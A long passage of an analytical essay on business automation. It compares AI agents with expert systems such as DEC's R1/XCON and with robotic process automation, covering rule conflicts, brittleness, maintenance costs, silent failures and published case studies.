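A manager who asks for a script may want to protect customers, or to be able to say that the system followed procedure. Executives' answers suggest both motives. For *Autonomy requires trust in AI*, HFS Research and the business-services company Genpact asked 545 senior executives what made it hard to trust agents to act alone. Compliance or regulatory exposure came first at 35%, followed by reputational damage at 34%, a lack of mature testing methods at 32% and blurred accountability at 31%. HFS Research concludes that the barrier isn't technical capability,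 but this seems inconsistent with the answer on testing and with the 30% who worried about incorrect data.

One executive in the study, a vice president at a financial-services firm, said that hesitation begins when a system can do something "that can’t be quietly reversed". An irreversible error harms customers even if the company handles it quietly, but the word "quietly" suggests that embarrassment matters too.

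Experiments on how people judge errors give the suspicion some support. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people chose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. A manager who expects this reaction has a reason to keep people in charge, but not to prefer scripts to agents, because scripts are algorithms too.

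*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) comes closer to that choice. Across eight experiments, consumers reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm had caused the harm than when a person had. Their reactions were harsher if the algorithm seemed human or used machine learning. A plain script might therefore attract less blame than a conversational agent that made the same mistake. Neither study tested current agents, and customers' opinions of a brand are only a rough guide to how a board treats a manager.

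The clearest sign of whether a company is protecting itself would be which errors it counts. A refund paid to the wrong person appears in the accounts and somebody has to explain it, but a refund wrongly refused may leave nothing behind except an annoyed customer who shops elsewhere. Controls on financial reporting reinforce this difference because they focus on unauthorised spending. A manager judged on visible errors could truthfully report that the order-date script had never made an improper payment, even though it turned away every customer whose parcel came late. A company that wanted the script for its customers' sake would also check a sample of the refusals.

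## What happened to expert systems and rules engines

Long before language models, companies used written rules to make skilled decisions. In the 1980s they built expert systems to configure computers, assess loan applications and find faults in equipment. A few of those systems ran long enough to show how much work it takes to maintain thousands of rules. They also showed that software can follow explicit rules at every step and still surprise the people who wrote them.

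### Match, choose, act, repeat

Many expert systems were *production systems*, named after "production", an old term for an if-then rule. A production system keeps its rules in one store and the facts of the current case in another, called working memory. A program called the interpreter finds every rule whose conditions match the facts, picks one, and carries out its actions, which change the facts. Other rules may match after the change, so the interpreter repeats this cycle until no rule matches.

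Picking one rule when several match is called *conflict resolution*. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how this worked in OPS, the language he used for an expert system called R1. If two rules match, and one uses all the facts the other uses plus some more, OPS picks the one that uses more, on the assumption that the rule's author wrote it for that particular situation.

Suppose the shop wrote part of its refund policy as three rules of this kind.

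```
APPROVE: if a claim is new and the damaged item arrived in the last 30 days,
         mark the claim approved
PAY:     if a claim is approved,
         pay it and mark it paid
REVIEW:  if a claim is approved and the customer's history shows three refunds this year,
         mark the claim for staff
```

A customer with three earlier refunds reports another broken kettle. On the first cycle, only APPROVE matches. On the second, both PAY and REVIEW match. PAY uses one fact, the approved claim, while REVIEW uses the claim and the customer's history, so the interpreter runs REVIEW first. REVIEW sends the claim to staff and PAY no longer matches, so the shop doesn't pay the refund until someone has looked at the case.

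But no rule states that REVIEW comes before PAY. Some months later, a programmer notices that payments fail when a customer's card has expired, and adds a precaution to PAY that requires a valid card on file. PAY now uses the claim and the card, while REVIEW uses the claim and the history. Neither set of facts contains the other, so the interpreter has to use another tie-breaker. A common one prefers the rule that matches the newest facts, so if the shop's software loads card details last, PAY runs first and the customer gets her refund. PAY also marks the claim as paid, so REVIEW no longer matches it and never runs. Nobody has edited REVIEW, and a test with an ordinary customer would find nothing wrong.

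A production system is a script, since the same facts always lead to the same next step. The graphs that now constrain language models spell out the sequence of steps, but in a production system the sequence follows from the conditions of all the rules together, plus the tie-breakers. Three rules make three pairs that could compete in this way, 750 make about 281,000, and 6,200 make about 19 million. Most of those pairs never match at the same moment, but a maintainer has to know which ones do. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes this difficulty in a system that turned astronomers' proposals into detailed observing parameters, where a maintainer who added one rule couldn't easily tell what else it would affect.

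### R1 at Digital Equipment Corporation

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then one of the largest computer makers, let its customers choose from several hundred components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Somebody had to check each order for missing or incompatible parts and draw diagrams of where the 90 or so components went. According to *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), DEC had already tried three times to automate this work with ordinary programs. In December 1978 it turned to McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He built R1, which DEC later renamed XCON.

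The first four rule counts in this table come from McDermott, the fifth from Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, and the last from Soloway, Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987).

| Date | Rules | State of the system |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype that could configure simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special situations added |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten in a newer version of OPS |
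| December 1980 | 850 | Missing knowledge and new tasks added |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | All US-made VAX-11 computers and some other machines |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half of the rules changing every year |

Bobrow and colleagues gave the count as about 3,500 in September 1986. Either the system grew very fast in the following year or their figure was already somewhat out of date.

R1's prototype took about three months of one person's time, and the special situations then needed twice as many rules as the basic task. This surprised McDermott, because R1 could already configure systems correctly without those rules. The fall to 500 rules in 1980 surprised him too. The new version did slightly more than the old one, but about 150 rules were gone because they were redundant or because a more general rule could replace several. He concluded that a program like R1 has to grow a little at a time,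 because experts only notice what they forgot to mention when they see the program make a mistake. Adding rules this way also leaves them poorly organised.

R1 seems at first to have failed badly in its first year of live use. Before DEC relied on it, six experts checked its work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, nearly all in details that DEC's human configurers never worked out. People at DEC expected it to get at least 90% of orders right soon afterwards. But from May to December 1980, the factories reported problems with about 40% of orders.

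But the reports agree quite well with the test. McDermott divides them into five kinds of roughly equal size: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong component descriptions, errors in the order as typed in, and confusion by the person reporting. The first three kinds are faults in R1 or its database, and they account for about 24% of orders. The test found twelve mistakes in 50 orders, which is also 24%, or a little less if some orders had more than one, so R1 had not become worse in live use. DEC had assumed that correcting the mistakes found in 50 orders would fix most of the others, although R1 had been tested on only a tiny fraction of the orders that customers could place.

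R1 did become a success. According to Bobrow and colleagues, DEC nearly cancelled it three times and more than 50 person-years went into it, but by 1986 it was configuring more than 97% of VAX-11 orders. Middlesex University's lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon* puts the savings at $25 million a year. R1 also configured similar orders in a much more consistent style than people had, so DEC could tune its factory to suit. The technical editors who had done the configuring kept their jobs and spent more time on the interesting cases.

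The rules still needed constant attention. If half of 6,200 rules change each year, that is about 12 every working day. Wright (1993) cites a DEC estimate that 40–50% of R1's product knowledge changed each year. Any program that configured DEC's computers would have had to keep up with the same new products, so this rate of change doesn't mean that half the rules were bad. The rule format mainly affected how much work each change took. As *A Short History of Configuration Technologies* points out, such rules mix knowledge about the product with knowledge about how to solve the problem. A new disk drive could therefore mean editing rules that also controlled the order of work.

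Accounts differ on how hard a typical change was. McDermott writes that new knowledge was easy to add once the experts had supplied it, and that two large new capabilities required almost no change to the existing rules. A commenter on Software Memories' *AI memories*, who helped move the system from the university to DEC, recalls that it would go into an endless loop after each batch of new rules, and that people spent hours finding the cause. This is one person's memory, decades later, of the system's early days. McDermott had more reason to be generous, but he was writing at the time. Both describe the move to the new version of OPS as taking much more work than expected.

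DEC found that ordinary programmers couldn't take over the rules immediately. Polit, who worked there, reports that the first maintenance group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon. DEC then set up a 14-week course for maintainers, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

### What RIME changed

By 1987, Soloway and colleagues judged XCON's performance satisfactory but found the system increasingly difficult to change. DEC was rewriting it in a new language, RIME. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call the maintenance problem a "nightmare" and attribute much of it to rules whose function nobody had specified. In the toy example, PAY and REVIEW have the same form, and nothing marks REVIEW as a safeguard that has to run first. A programmer who knew REVIEW was a safeguard would have been more careful about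 changing PAY.

Stating what a rule is for also limits when it should run, because a rule that proposes a component has to come before one that installs it. But this fixes the order less strictly than a diagram of every step would, and RIME was still a rule-based language. Its use does not prove that DEC replaced rule matching with a fixed sequence.

Parts of R1 had followed an explicit order from the start. McDermott had divided the job into sequential subtasks and grouped the rules by subtask. The commenter on Software Memories also remembers that the rules incremented a counter called "T" as they ran, which forced them into a set order. In his view, this removed the main promised benefit of expert systems, that the interpreter would pick the best rule by itself.

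Yen and colleagues went further in an experimental system separate from RIME. Each operation in that system has a written policy for choosing among the methods that apply, such as "take the most specific" or "take all of them". A car's warning display, for example, should take all of them, because a driver with a low tyre and low brake fluid needs to know about both. The researchers argue that this makes the rules more predictable, because a maintainer can read the policy instead of working out what the interpreter's built-in tie-breakers will do.

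Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential to make XCON easier to maintain while DEC was still writing the new version. Their assessment is therefore evidence of what DEC thought was wrong with the old system, but not that the new one was cheaper to run.

### Brittleness

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) write in *CYC* that large software is limited mainly by the labour needed to build it and by its brittleness on problems its builders didn't foresee. Expert systems suffered badly from both. A brittle system fails sharply on an unfamiliar problem, whereas people usually do only slightly worse or ask a question.

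R1 is a well-documented example. About a fifth of the orders that reached DEC's factories lacked some necessary part. R1 added the missing parts to the configuration, which was one of the main reasons for building it. In July 1980, a factory manager complained that these additions made R1 less helpful. When an order was incomplete, the factory assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest. R1's diagrams showed a complete machine, so the technicians couldn't use them for that order, even if only one part was missing.

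R1's rules about computers were correct, but they failed because the builders didn't know about a factory practice. The fix, which took less than a month of one person's work, was to have R1 configure each incomplete order a second time, without the components that depended on a missing part. A new employee would probably have learned about the practice on the first morning by asking what to do with an incomplete order.

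That failure was at least easy to see. Bobrow and colleagues use Mycin, an expert system for medical diagnosis and treatment, to explain why other failures might not be. Mycin's rules linked symptoms to diseases, but it had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it. Systems like this often don't state the limits of their knowledge. If a patient has a condition the rules don't cover but symptoms they do, the rules will still match, and the system will give an answer in the usual form. The commenter on Software Memories recalls that expert systems for diagnosing network faults in the 1990s also gave absurd answers to problems slightly beyond their rules. He worked for a competitor, but his description fits what Bobrow and colleagues had written a decade earlier.

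Brittleness adds to the work of maintenance, because the usual fix for an unforeseen case is to add another rule. A single rule is easy to write, but once a system has a few thousand, somebody has to work out how each new one will affect the rest.

### How the early systems fared

R1 was one of the best-known successes, so it's a poor guide to how expert systems did in general. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) took a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications, located an important subset of the systems by telephone, and asked what had become of them by 1992. About a third were still thriving, and most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. That works out at a loss of about 20% a year.

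In most cases, Gill found, the systems fell out of use because users didn't accept them, the developers left, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities changed. These systems hadn't failed to meet their technical or economic goals.

This is a reason to be cautious about explaining the decline of expert systems by brittleness alone. But managerial and technical causes are hard to separate here. Losing a developer does much more damage if nobody else can understand the rules, and DEC's experience suggests that a replacement might need a year to learn them. Users may also reject a system that meets its accuracy target because they can't correct it when it's wrong. Gill's list of causes is therefore compatible with the technology having made ordinary management problems more likely to end a project.

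These figures also lack a comparison group. Companies abandon ordinary software too, and a 20% annual loss might be normal for new business systems built in the 1980s. Expert systems were a disappointment mainly compared with the forecasts. Analysts had predicted a $4 billion market, but the actual market was about a tenth of that.

Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2003), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, followed a few systems over a longer period and in more detail. They looked back at eight that Nokia's research centre had developed between 1986 and 1990. Five helped with planning and design, two with diagnosis or technical documents, and one with loan decisions. The three researchers had worked on the systems and chose ones that had lasted, so the study shows what lasting systems turned into but not how often such systems succeed.

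Nokia Planner is the clearest case. Its developers set out to automate project planning and tracking. After the first prototype, they shifted their focus from automation to visualisation, and the product became a graphical tool for arranging tasks and resources. It could still schedule all the tasks automatically to make the project as short as possible, but users mostly ignored this feature and moved tasks by hand because that gave them more flexibility.

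Nurminen and colleagues report that Nokia's developers moved away from automation before users' preference for manual control emerged with the later version. They don't attribute the change to this preference, which may better explain why the change lasted than why it happened.

This is a retreat in the strict sense, since the developers planned one level of automation and later delivered less. In almost all of the eight systems, the developers began with much higher ambitions for automation than they achieved, and they removed the more advanced AI modules along the way. With CabCon, which designed cables, they didn't adjust enough. Its rules couldn't generate the variety of cables that customers needed, and it had no graphical interface for correcting the designs, so engineers got unsatisfactory results that were awkward to fix. CabCon never got beyond mainly experimental use.

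The loan system, MATIAS, by contrast, automated the work to a high degree for bank staff who weren't experts. It held a few thousand if-then rules about farming loans in Finland, and was the only deployed system of the eight that used such rules successfully. Nurminen and colleagues argue that if-then rules suit legal reasoning but not engineering, where knowledge is largely formulas and relationships between parts. Most of what MATIAS needed was already in documents on loan policy and regulation. People had already decided the right answers, so the system didn't have to reproduce an expert's judgement. Even so, the developers had trouble checking and maintaining so many rules.

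The users mattered as well as the type of knowledge. Experts at Nokia wanted to understand and adjust a solution before accepting it, and they could make up for missing automation with their own experience. The bank staff relied more or less blindly on the result and didn't much care how MATIAS reached it. A company that observes only its expert users could easily conclude, mistakenly, that none of its users want automation.

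### From expert systems to rules engines

The technology behind expert systems remained in use after the market for them had gone. Software Memories, written by someone who dealt with the expert-system vendors of the 1980s, notes that the core of their products was what people would now call a rules engine. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, eventually came to own one of these vendors, Neuron Data. W3C's *RIF Production Rule Dialect* (2012) updated a standard format for exchanging production rules between systems. One of its three editors worked for IBM/ILOG and another for Oracle, so production rules still mattered to some of the largest suppliers of business software.

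Storing the rules separately makes them easier to change. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 to 45 days, an analyst can change one rule without anyone touching the code that takes payments or sends emails. The company can also keep a dated copy of each version and show which rule was in force on a given day. Expert systems had the same separation, but Nurminen and colleagues found that building a general engine takes work and the result usually runs more slowly. In three of their eight systems, developers gave up the separation and mixed the knowledge into ordinary code.

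Speed depends mostly on how the engine finds the rules that match. With 1,000 facts and 1,000 rules of two conditions each, testing every condition against every fact takes two million tests per cycle, even if only one fact has changed since the last. The Rete algorithm avoids most of these tests by storing earlier results. Charles Forgy, the principal designer of OPS, invented it in the 1970s, and at least one vendor later sold its product largely on Rete's speed.

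Rete turns the rules' conditions into a network of nodes. In the shop's case, one node would hold all approved claims, another all customers with three refunds this year, and a third all the pairs in which such a customer has made such a claim. PAY and REVIEW share the first node. When a claim becomes approved, the engine adds it to that node and passes it only to the nodes that depend on that one. One changed fact then needs at most 2,000 simple tests, plus some work on combinations, but the engine uses more memory. Rete finds the same matches as the slow method and doesn't affect conflict resolution, so the shop would still mistakenly pay the customer with three refunds.

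Two other features of modern rules engines do deal with order. One is the *decision table*, which sets out the conditions in columns and gives one outcome per row.

| Arrived in last 30 days | Price up to $100 | Three refunds this year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | Any | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Any | Staff |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Staff |
| Yes | Yes | No | Pay |

Three yes-or-no conditions have eight possible combinations. The first row covers four, the second covers two, and the last two rows cover one each. Every combination therefore falls in exactly one row, so the engine can read the rows in any order. Software can check the table and report any gap or overlap. If a programmer added a column for an expired card, they would have to specify an outcome for each new combination to pass the check, including an approved claim from someone with three refunds.

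Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations, so 20 conditions give more than a million. "Any" entries shorten the table, but people still tend to split a big decision into several small tables. A complete table can also be brittle because it covers only the conditions in its columns, so the customer whose neighbour kept her kettle for five weeks would still be refused.

A *rule flow* is a diagram that fixes the order in which groups of rules run. The shop could put REVIEW in a group called "checks" and PAY in a group called "payment", with an arrow from the first to the second. The engine would finish the checks before it ran any payment rule, whatever conditions somebody later added to PAY. It would still match and choose rules as before within each group. This is close to what McDermott did with his subtasks, except that a manager can now read the order in a diagram. The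 graphs that companies now put around language models are also similar, with prompts in place of groups of rules.

### Whether expert systems disappeared

Expert systems largely disappeared as products that companies bought to have an "expert". Several vendors failed or moved into other kinds of software, and the market never came close to forecasts. But the method survived inside other programs, where few people would call it AI. Seven of Nokia's eight systems worked only as part of a larger program, and over the years developers moved most of them to mainstream software and hardware. Nurminen and colleagues came to think it had been a mistake to treat expert systems as a separate field.

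Software that does R1's job is still sold today. Cincom's *Knowledge-Based Configuration*, a vendor's page about sales software, describes a system that guides a salesperson through a complex order and blocks invalid combinations. The page's sales pitch is that users "do not need deep product expertise", a claim DEC could also have made about R1. It is hard to say how common such systems are, because nobody counts the rules embedded in pricing, lending and ordering software.

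The claim that the software could replace the expert was scaled back the most. The narrower claim, that it could do the routine part of an expert's job, proved correct for R1 and for most of the Nokia systems. These Nokia systems took over calculations and hardware details and left the design decisions to engineers, who could handle conflicting goals and late changes that no rule covered.

### How far the comparison goes

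Expert systems went from big promises to disappointment to modest use as components, but this history is a limited guide to what will happen to AI agents. Expert systems followed rules from the beginning, so no company moved decisions from a model to a script. When Nokia's developers scaled back automation, they returned decisions to people. A company that scripts an agent today mostly moves decisions into code, which may then run with less human involvement than the agent did, as it does on Microsoft's cloud network.

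Expert systems also had much less autonomy than their name suggests. R1 drew diagrams, and in its first year a technical editor checked them before anyone assembled a computer. The history of expert systems therefore shows a good deal about how companies maintain rules, but very little about how they react when software takes consequential actions by itself.

The rules were also written differently. McDermott had to show R1's mistakes to experts, ask them what it should have done, and write their answers as rules by hand. A language model can now draft a workflow from a written procedure or from records of an agent's successful runs. This removes much of the labour that Lenat and colleagues complained about, but someone still has to understand the result. If a system as large as XCON needed 12 rule changes a day and a reviewer spent half an hour on each, reviewing alone would take six hours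 a day, even if drafting took no time.

Language models have also reduced one kind of brittleness. Lenat and colleagues thought that the alternatives to hand-written rules failed to scale up because they lacked a large base of real-world knowledge, and language models have a great deal of it. A model can infer from an email about that neighbour why the delivery date is misleading. But a workflow doesn't use this ability if the model's only task is to extract an order number and a reason.

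## What robotic process automation shows about brittle scripts

Robotic process automation (RPA), which became popular around 2015, does a clerk's typing, whereas expert systems were meant to reproduce a specialist's decisions. The "robot" is a program that logs in with its own user name and password, as an employee would. Plattfaut, Rehse and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic process automation*, consider RPA best suited to frequent, simple and repetitive work, such as moving data between systems.

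In one way, RPA is a closer precedent for today's agents than R1 was. An RPA robot changes records itself, so its mistakes take effect at once, whereas R1 drew diagrams for people to follow.

### How a robot finds a field

A robot finds the total on an invoice by using a *selector*, a stored description of where the field is, whereas a clerk would look for the word "total". The selector might be a position on the screen, the field's internal name in the code of a web page, or its place among other fields, such as the third row of a table. A selector based on screen position stops working if somebody moves the window. One based on the internal name still works after the window moves, but not if somebody renames the field.

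Suppose the shop from the refund example buys its kettles from a supplier that posts invoices on a website. The shop uses a software robot to enter them in its accounts.

```
each morning: log in to the supplier's website; list the new invoices
for each invoice:
    order = text of the field named "po_no"
    total = figure in the third row of the table
    if order is not in the purchasing records: add to STAFF list; skip
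    if total is not a number, or exceeds the price agreed: add to STAFF list; skip
    open the accounts program; type in order and total; press Save
    write every value to the log
```

On an ordinary day, 40 invoices arrive. A typical one has three rows: goods $500, tax $100, total $600. The robot copies the $600, finds that it matches the agreed price, and saves it. One invoice has no order number, so the robot puts it on the staff list and a clerk phones the supplier. The robot quickly enters the other 39 in the accounts.

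If the supplier then redesigns the page and renames the order field, the robot can't find "po_no" and stops at the first invoice. By mid-morning somebody notices that no invoices have reached the accounts. A clerk enters the day's invoices by hand, and a developer changes one line of the script.

If the supplier instead adds a row for delivery and another for the subtotal, the third row contains the subtotal, $500. The robot saves it because it is a number and doesn't exceed the agreed price. It does the same with all the other invoices. After five working days, the shop has underpaid 200 invoices by a total of about $20,000, and the log looks normal.

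### Why companies bought robots

Connecting two old programs usually means building an interface through which they can exchange data, which takes specialists. A software robot needs only the programs' existing screens. Herm, Janiesch and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for implementing robotic process automation projects*, explain that the department doing the work could therefore often run the project itself, quickly and at fairly low cost. They also describe the result as less robust, and sometimes only a stopgap until the company can afford a proper connection.

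Managers also liked having a procedure they could inspect. In Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?* (2017), companies reported recovering the cost of their robots in under 12 months. 92% said RPA had met or exceeded their expectations on compliance, but only 59% said so about cutting costs, even though lower costs were a large part of the sales pitch.

The best-known success is at Telefónica O2, a British mobile network, described in *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015). In 2010, O2 tried robots from the vendor Blue Prism on two simple processes, one of which moved customers' numbers to new SIM cards. The robot worked so fast that O2's security team mistook it for an intruder and investigated. Another team automated two processes with conventional software in about the same time, but O2 projected that automating ten processes that way would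 take up to three years to pay back, compared with ten months using robots.

Part of that difference may come from how O2 counted costs. The robots needed back-office staff instead of the software developers that conventional projects needed. The department reassigned these staff with no effect on its budget, although their time presumably had some value to O2.

By April 2015, O2 had more than 160 robots working on 15 core processes. A team of three had built the automations, which handled 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month, about 35% of the back office's total. Lacity and colleagues give a three-year return of 650% to 800%. The journal version, *Robotic Process Automation at Telefonica O2* (Lacity and Willcocks, 2016), gives annual returns of up to 200%, or at most 600% over three years. Both returns are high, but the gap between them suggests that neither figure is very exact.

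Blue Prism sponsored the research, and most of the account comes from Wayne Butterfield, the manager who introduced the robots. The 2015 paper gives no error rate, count of exceptions or hours spent on repairs. Butterfield said he could count on one hand the times Blue Prism's software had gone down in five years, but that covers only crashes and would leave out the robot's best-known mistake. When customers could first preorder the iPhone, some keen customers ordered it several times. The robot shipped them several phones, where a clerk would probably have guessed that they wanted one. O2 then had to write rules for things its staff had never needed to be told.

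### The failure record

Companies adopted RPA faster than academics studied it, as *Robotic process automation contemporary themes and challenges* (2020) points out, and much of the evidence on failure comes from interviews. For *A typology of challenges in the context of robotic process automation*, Kraus, Fißler and Schlegel interviewed six consultants in 2021. They described robots that needed new code whenever a screen, a data source or a connected program changed. One said that constant adaptation could "ruin the business case". The consultants also found that companies rarely had a written description of the process, and that employees who had done the work for years often had little understanding of it. Six consultants are too few to show how common these problems are, and consultants have some reason to blame their clients. But the way selectors work explains why changed screens break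 robots, so that claim hardly depends on the interviews.

*Why RPA deployments fail*, from the vendor UiPath, also acknowledges that many companies underestimate the work needed after launch and expect robots to keep running without support. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, which covers an interview study of RPA in accounting, lists underestimated costs, weak security controls and the use of robots as a "Band-Aid" on faulty systems as problems. It adds that employees may forget how to do the automated work themselves.

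Exceptions also create a lot of work for staff. For *What Do You See in Your Bot?* (2021), Oshri and Plugge interviewed 15 people at KAS Bank in Amsterdam, which had automated 20 financial processes with five robots. Poor data caused most of the exceptions. If a field for numbers contained letters, for example, the robot flagged the transaction and left it for staff. The bank wanted a robot to handle 2,000 transactions a week, but 20% of the transactions in a trial became exceptions. At that rate, staff would still have to handle 400 a week.

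A robot that handles 80% of transactions successfully can save much less than 80% of the labour. If a clerk needs three minutes to enter a transaction by hand, 2,000 transactions take 100 hours. If the robot fails on 400 of them, and each takes ten minutes because somebody has to work out what went wrong, the exceptions take about 67 hours and the robot saves only about a third of the labour. The remaining work may also be less pleasant. Some of KAS Bank's staff moved into improving the processes, but others found it discouraging to fix isolated errors on a robot's instructions and looked for other jobs.

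Repairs can also explain why many programmes stalled after a good start. Suppose a team can complete 100 jobs a year, each either automating a new process or repairing an existing one. If every running process needs four repairs a year, the team has no time to automate more once 25 are running. Leslie Willcocks, one of the O2 researchers, studied 13 companies in 2015 and 2016. He told Outsourcing Journal in *The IT Function and RPA* that he had found considerable benefits but "surprisingly slow take-up", although it was accelerating by then. Repairs were probably only one reason, since pilots also stalled for lack of a plan or trained staff.

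### Where "30 to 50% fail" comes from

Almost everyone who writes about RPA failures repeats that 30% to 50% of first projects fail. This figure seems to come from EY's *Get ready for robots* (2016), where the consultancy said it had "seen as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". EY gave no sample and did not define failure. It also said that companies often called it in after a first attempt had failed, so it may have seen an unusually high share of failed projects. EY was also advertising for more of that work.

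Later sources stated the figure with increasing confidence. By 2019, EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* presented it as the finding of "an EY study". *Automation*, by another consultancy, ISG, attributes "up to 50 percent" to "some studies". Herm and colleagues wrote in 2022 that an estimated "up to 50%" of initial implementations fail, citing a 2019 article by two accounting researchers. Kraus and colleagues cite Herm and colleagues for the statement that "around 50%" of RPA projects fail, which omits both the lower end of the original range and the word "initial".

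The remaining evidence is the impression of EY, a consultancy, that many first attempts before 2017 went badly. It reveals little about brittleness, because EY blamed poor planning and explicitly said the technology was not at fault. The ten common mistakes EY lists are mostly managerial, such as having no business case or training staff too briefly, but one concerns exceptions. EY advised companies to automate the easiest 70% of a process and leave the other 30% to people, because that part often involves "convoluted exception handling" and can double the delivery time.

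### Stopping, repeating and improvising

Robots, like agents, can fail without a visible error. The invoice robot failed sometimes with an error and sometimes without one, depending on which part of the page had changed. Plattfaut and colleagues report a real case from a 2023 panel discussion. A company's robot copied exchange rates from a website into its accounting system, until the website changed and the robot began entering wrong data. The company needed a week to find and fix the fault because few people still remembered how that step worked.

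An agent would probably have coped with the redesigned invoice, since it can read the words "total including tax". It is more likely to go wrong on the invoice with no order number, which the robot left for a clerk. An agent might look through the open orders, find one from the same supplier for $600, and enter the invoice against it. That match may be right, but if it is wrong, the entry will still look reasonable.

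The two kinds of silent failure can do equal damage but be very different to deal with. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 invoices a year. The robot copies the wrong row for one week and is right for the rest of the year. The agent handles every redesign but gets a random 2% of invoices wrong. Somebody checks 20 invoices each week.

| | Robot stops | Robot copies the wrong row | Agent improvises |
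|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries in a year | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| When they occur | – | In one week | Throughout the year |
| Chance that a check of 20 in an affected week finds one | – | 100% | About 33% |
| What finding one reveals | – | All the others | Only that one |

The weekly check is certain to catch the robot's error, because every invoice that week is wrong, but it has only a one-in-three chance of catching an error by the agent (1 − 0.98²⁰). The agent's errors are clearly worse for the shop.

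A robot's repeated mistake is worse when the volume is high and nobody can undo the action. At O2's 400,000 transactions a month, a robot that gets every transaction wrong makes over 13,000 errors a day, and a weekly check would come far too late. Stopping is usually the safest way to fail, but it can also be the most harmful if the work is urgent. A payroll robot that halts on payday makes no wrong payments, but it leaves the staff unpaid.

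Developers can add checks that turn some of a robot's silent failures into exceptions, but this adds to the staff's work. If the invoice robot had checked that the row's label was "Total" and that the amount equalled the agreed price, it would have stopped after the redesign.

### A robot and an agent on the same task

Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, built a robot and an agent for the same job at a Brazilian medical practice. Each had to log in to a laboratory's website, find a doctor's patients, and download only their mammography and breast ultrasound reports. Both processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

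| Both rounds together | Robot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, out of 456 | 451 | 440 |
| Reports missed | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong or duplicate documents downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The robot outperformed the agent on every measure. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and now dated Google model, so a stronger model might do better, probably at a higher price. The model mainly navigated the website, while ordinary code selected the exams by date and keyword, captured the documents and checked for duplicates. Using the model even for this limited role made the job about 13 times slower.

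The mistakes are more informative than the scores. The robot's five errors were silent. Reports appeared in a frame within the page, and the robot sometimes took the largest frame when the report was in another, or read a frame that was still loading. Schulz and colleagues found the cause in the logs and corrected it, and the errors didn't recur in later tests. The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, on the same patients, and the researchers leave the reason to future work. They also state that both systems collected every expected exam for every registered patient, but this can't be true of the first round, when the agent missed five reports.

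The website's layout never changed during the experiment, so the agent's main advantage, adapting to such changes, was not tested. Schulz and colleagues did not measure upkeep either, but their cost figures allow a rough estimate of when it would matter. The agent cost about $0.157 more per report than the robot. If repairing the robot takes a day of a developer's time, say $500, the agent's extra cost reaches that sum after about 3,200 reports. The doctor in the study needed 71 reports from two years of exams, so the robot would save about $11, far less than the cost of one repair. At O2's volume, the agent's extra cost would be about $63,000 a month, enough for about 125 repairs.

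This leaves out the cost of errors, and agents also need some upkeep. But it suggests that agents will first replace robots, or people, in low-volume work that changes often. There is plenty of such work. O2, for example, automated a process only if doing so saved at least three full-time jobs, and left smaller processes to staff.

### Exceptions as a reason for more autonomy

*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how many established RPA and workflow platforms have added blocks that call an AI agent. A customer can drag one into a workflow like any other step, for example to draft an email reply or send a message to the right employee. These workflows typically start on a schedule or in response to an event, then run unattended. Running them unattended made sense when every step was a fixed, tested rule, but a company may need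 to add an approval step when the workflow includes an agent.

Researchers had anticipated this. *ProAgent* (2023) proposed that agents build workflows and make decisions within them, because hand-written rules handle decisions that depend on the situation poorly. *SmartFlow* (Jain, Paliwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that uses language models and image recognition and is intended to adapt to changed screens without human help. *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026) argues that tasks no longer divide into those that can be automated and those that can't, because agents can attempt the second kind too, with varying success.

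The work that scripts still require pushes companies in the same direction. Staff have to handle each exception, and developers have to update the script when a screen changes. Once a company has automated the easy cases, it notices this work more because it is most of what is left. KAS Bank's managing director of operations said the bank intended to use "cognitive solutions" on more complex exceptions. The loss of knowledge that the accounting study describes adds to the pressure, because if employees forget how the process works, they handle exceptions more slowly and software looks better by comparison.

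This arrangement gives the agent the hardest cases. Suppose an agent is right about 99% of ordinary transactions and 80% of exceptions. With KAS Bank's mix of the two, its overall accuracy would be about 95%. A manager who knew only that figure would expect 19 errors in a week's 400 exceptions, but there would be 80. The agent's decisions on exceptions are also harder to verify, because there is no rule to check them against.

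Companies have other, often better, ways to reduce exceptions. If people enter letters in a number field, a form that rejects letters solves the problem without any need for judgement. KAS Bank had staff review the robots' failures every two months and trace their causes, and the developers used the findings to simplify the processes. Before O2 bought any robots, it abolished some processes, including a check of hundreds of thousands of orders that might find one that hadn't gone out. Companies face the most pressure to adopt autonomy where they can't change the source of the exceptions, such as a supplier's website or a customer's email.

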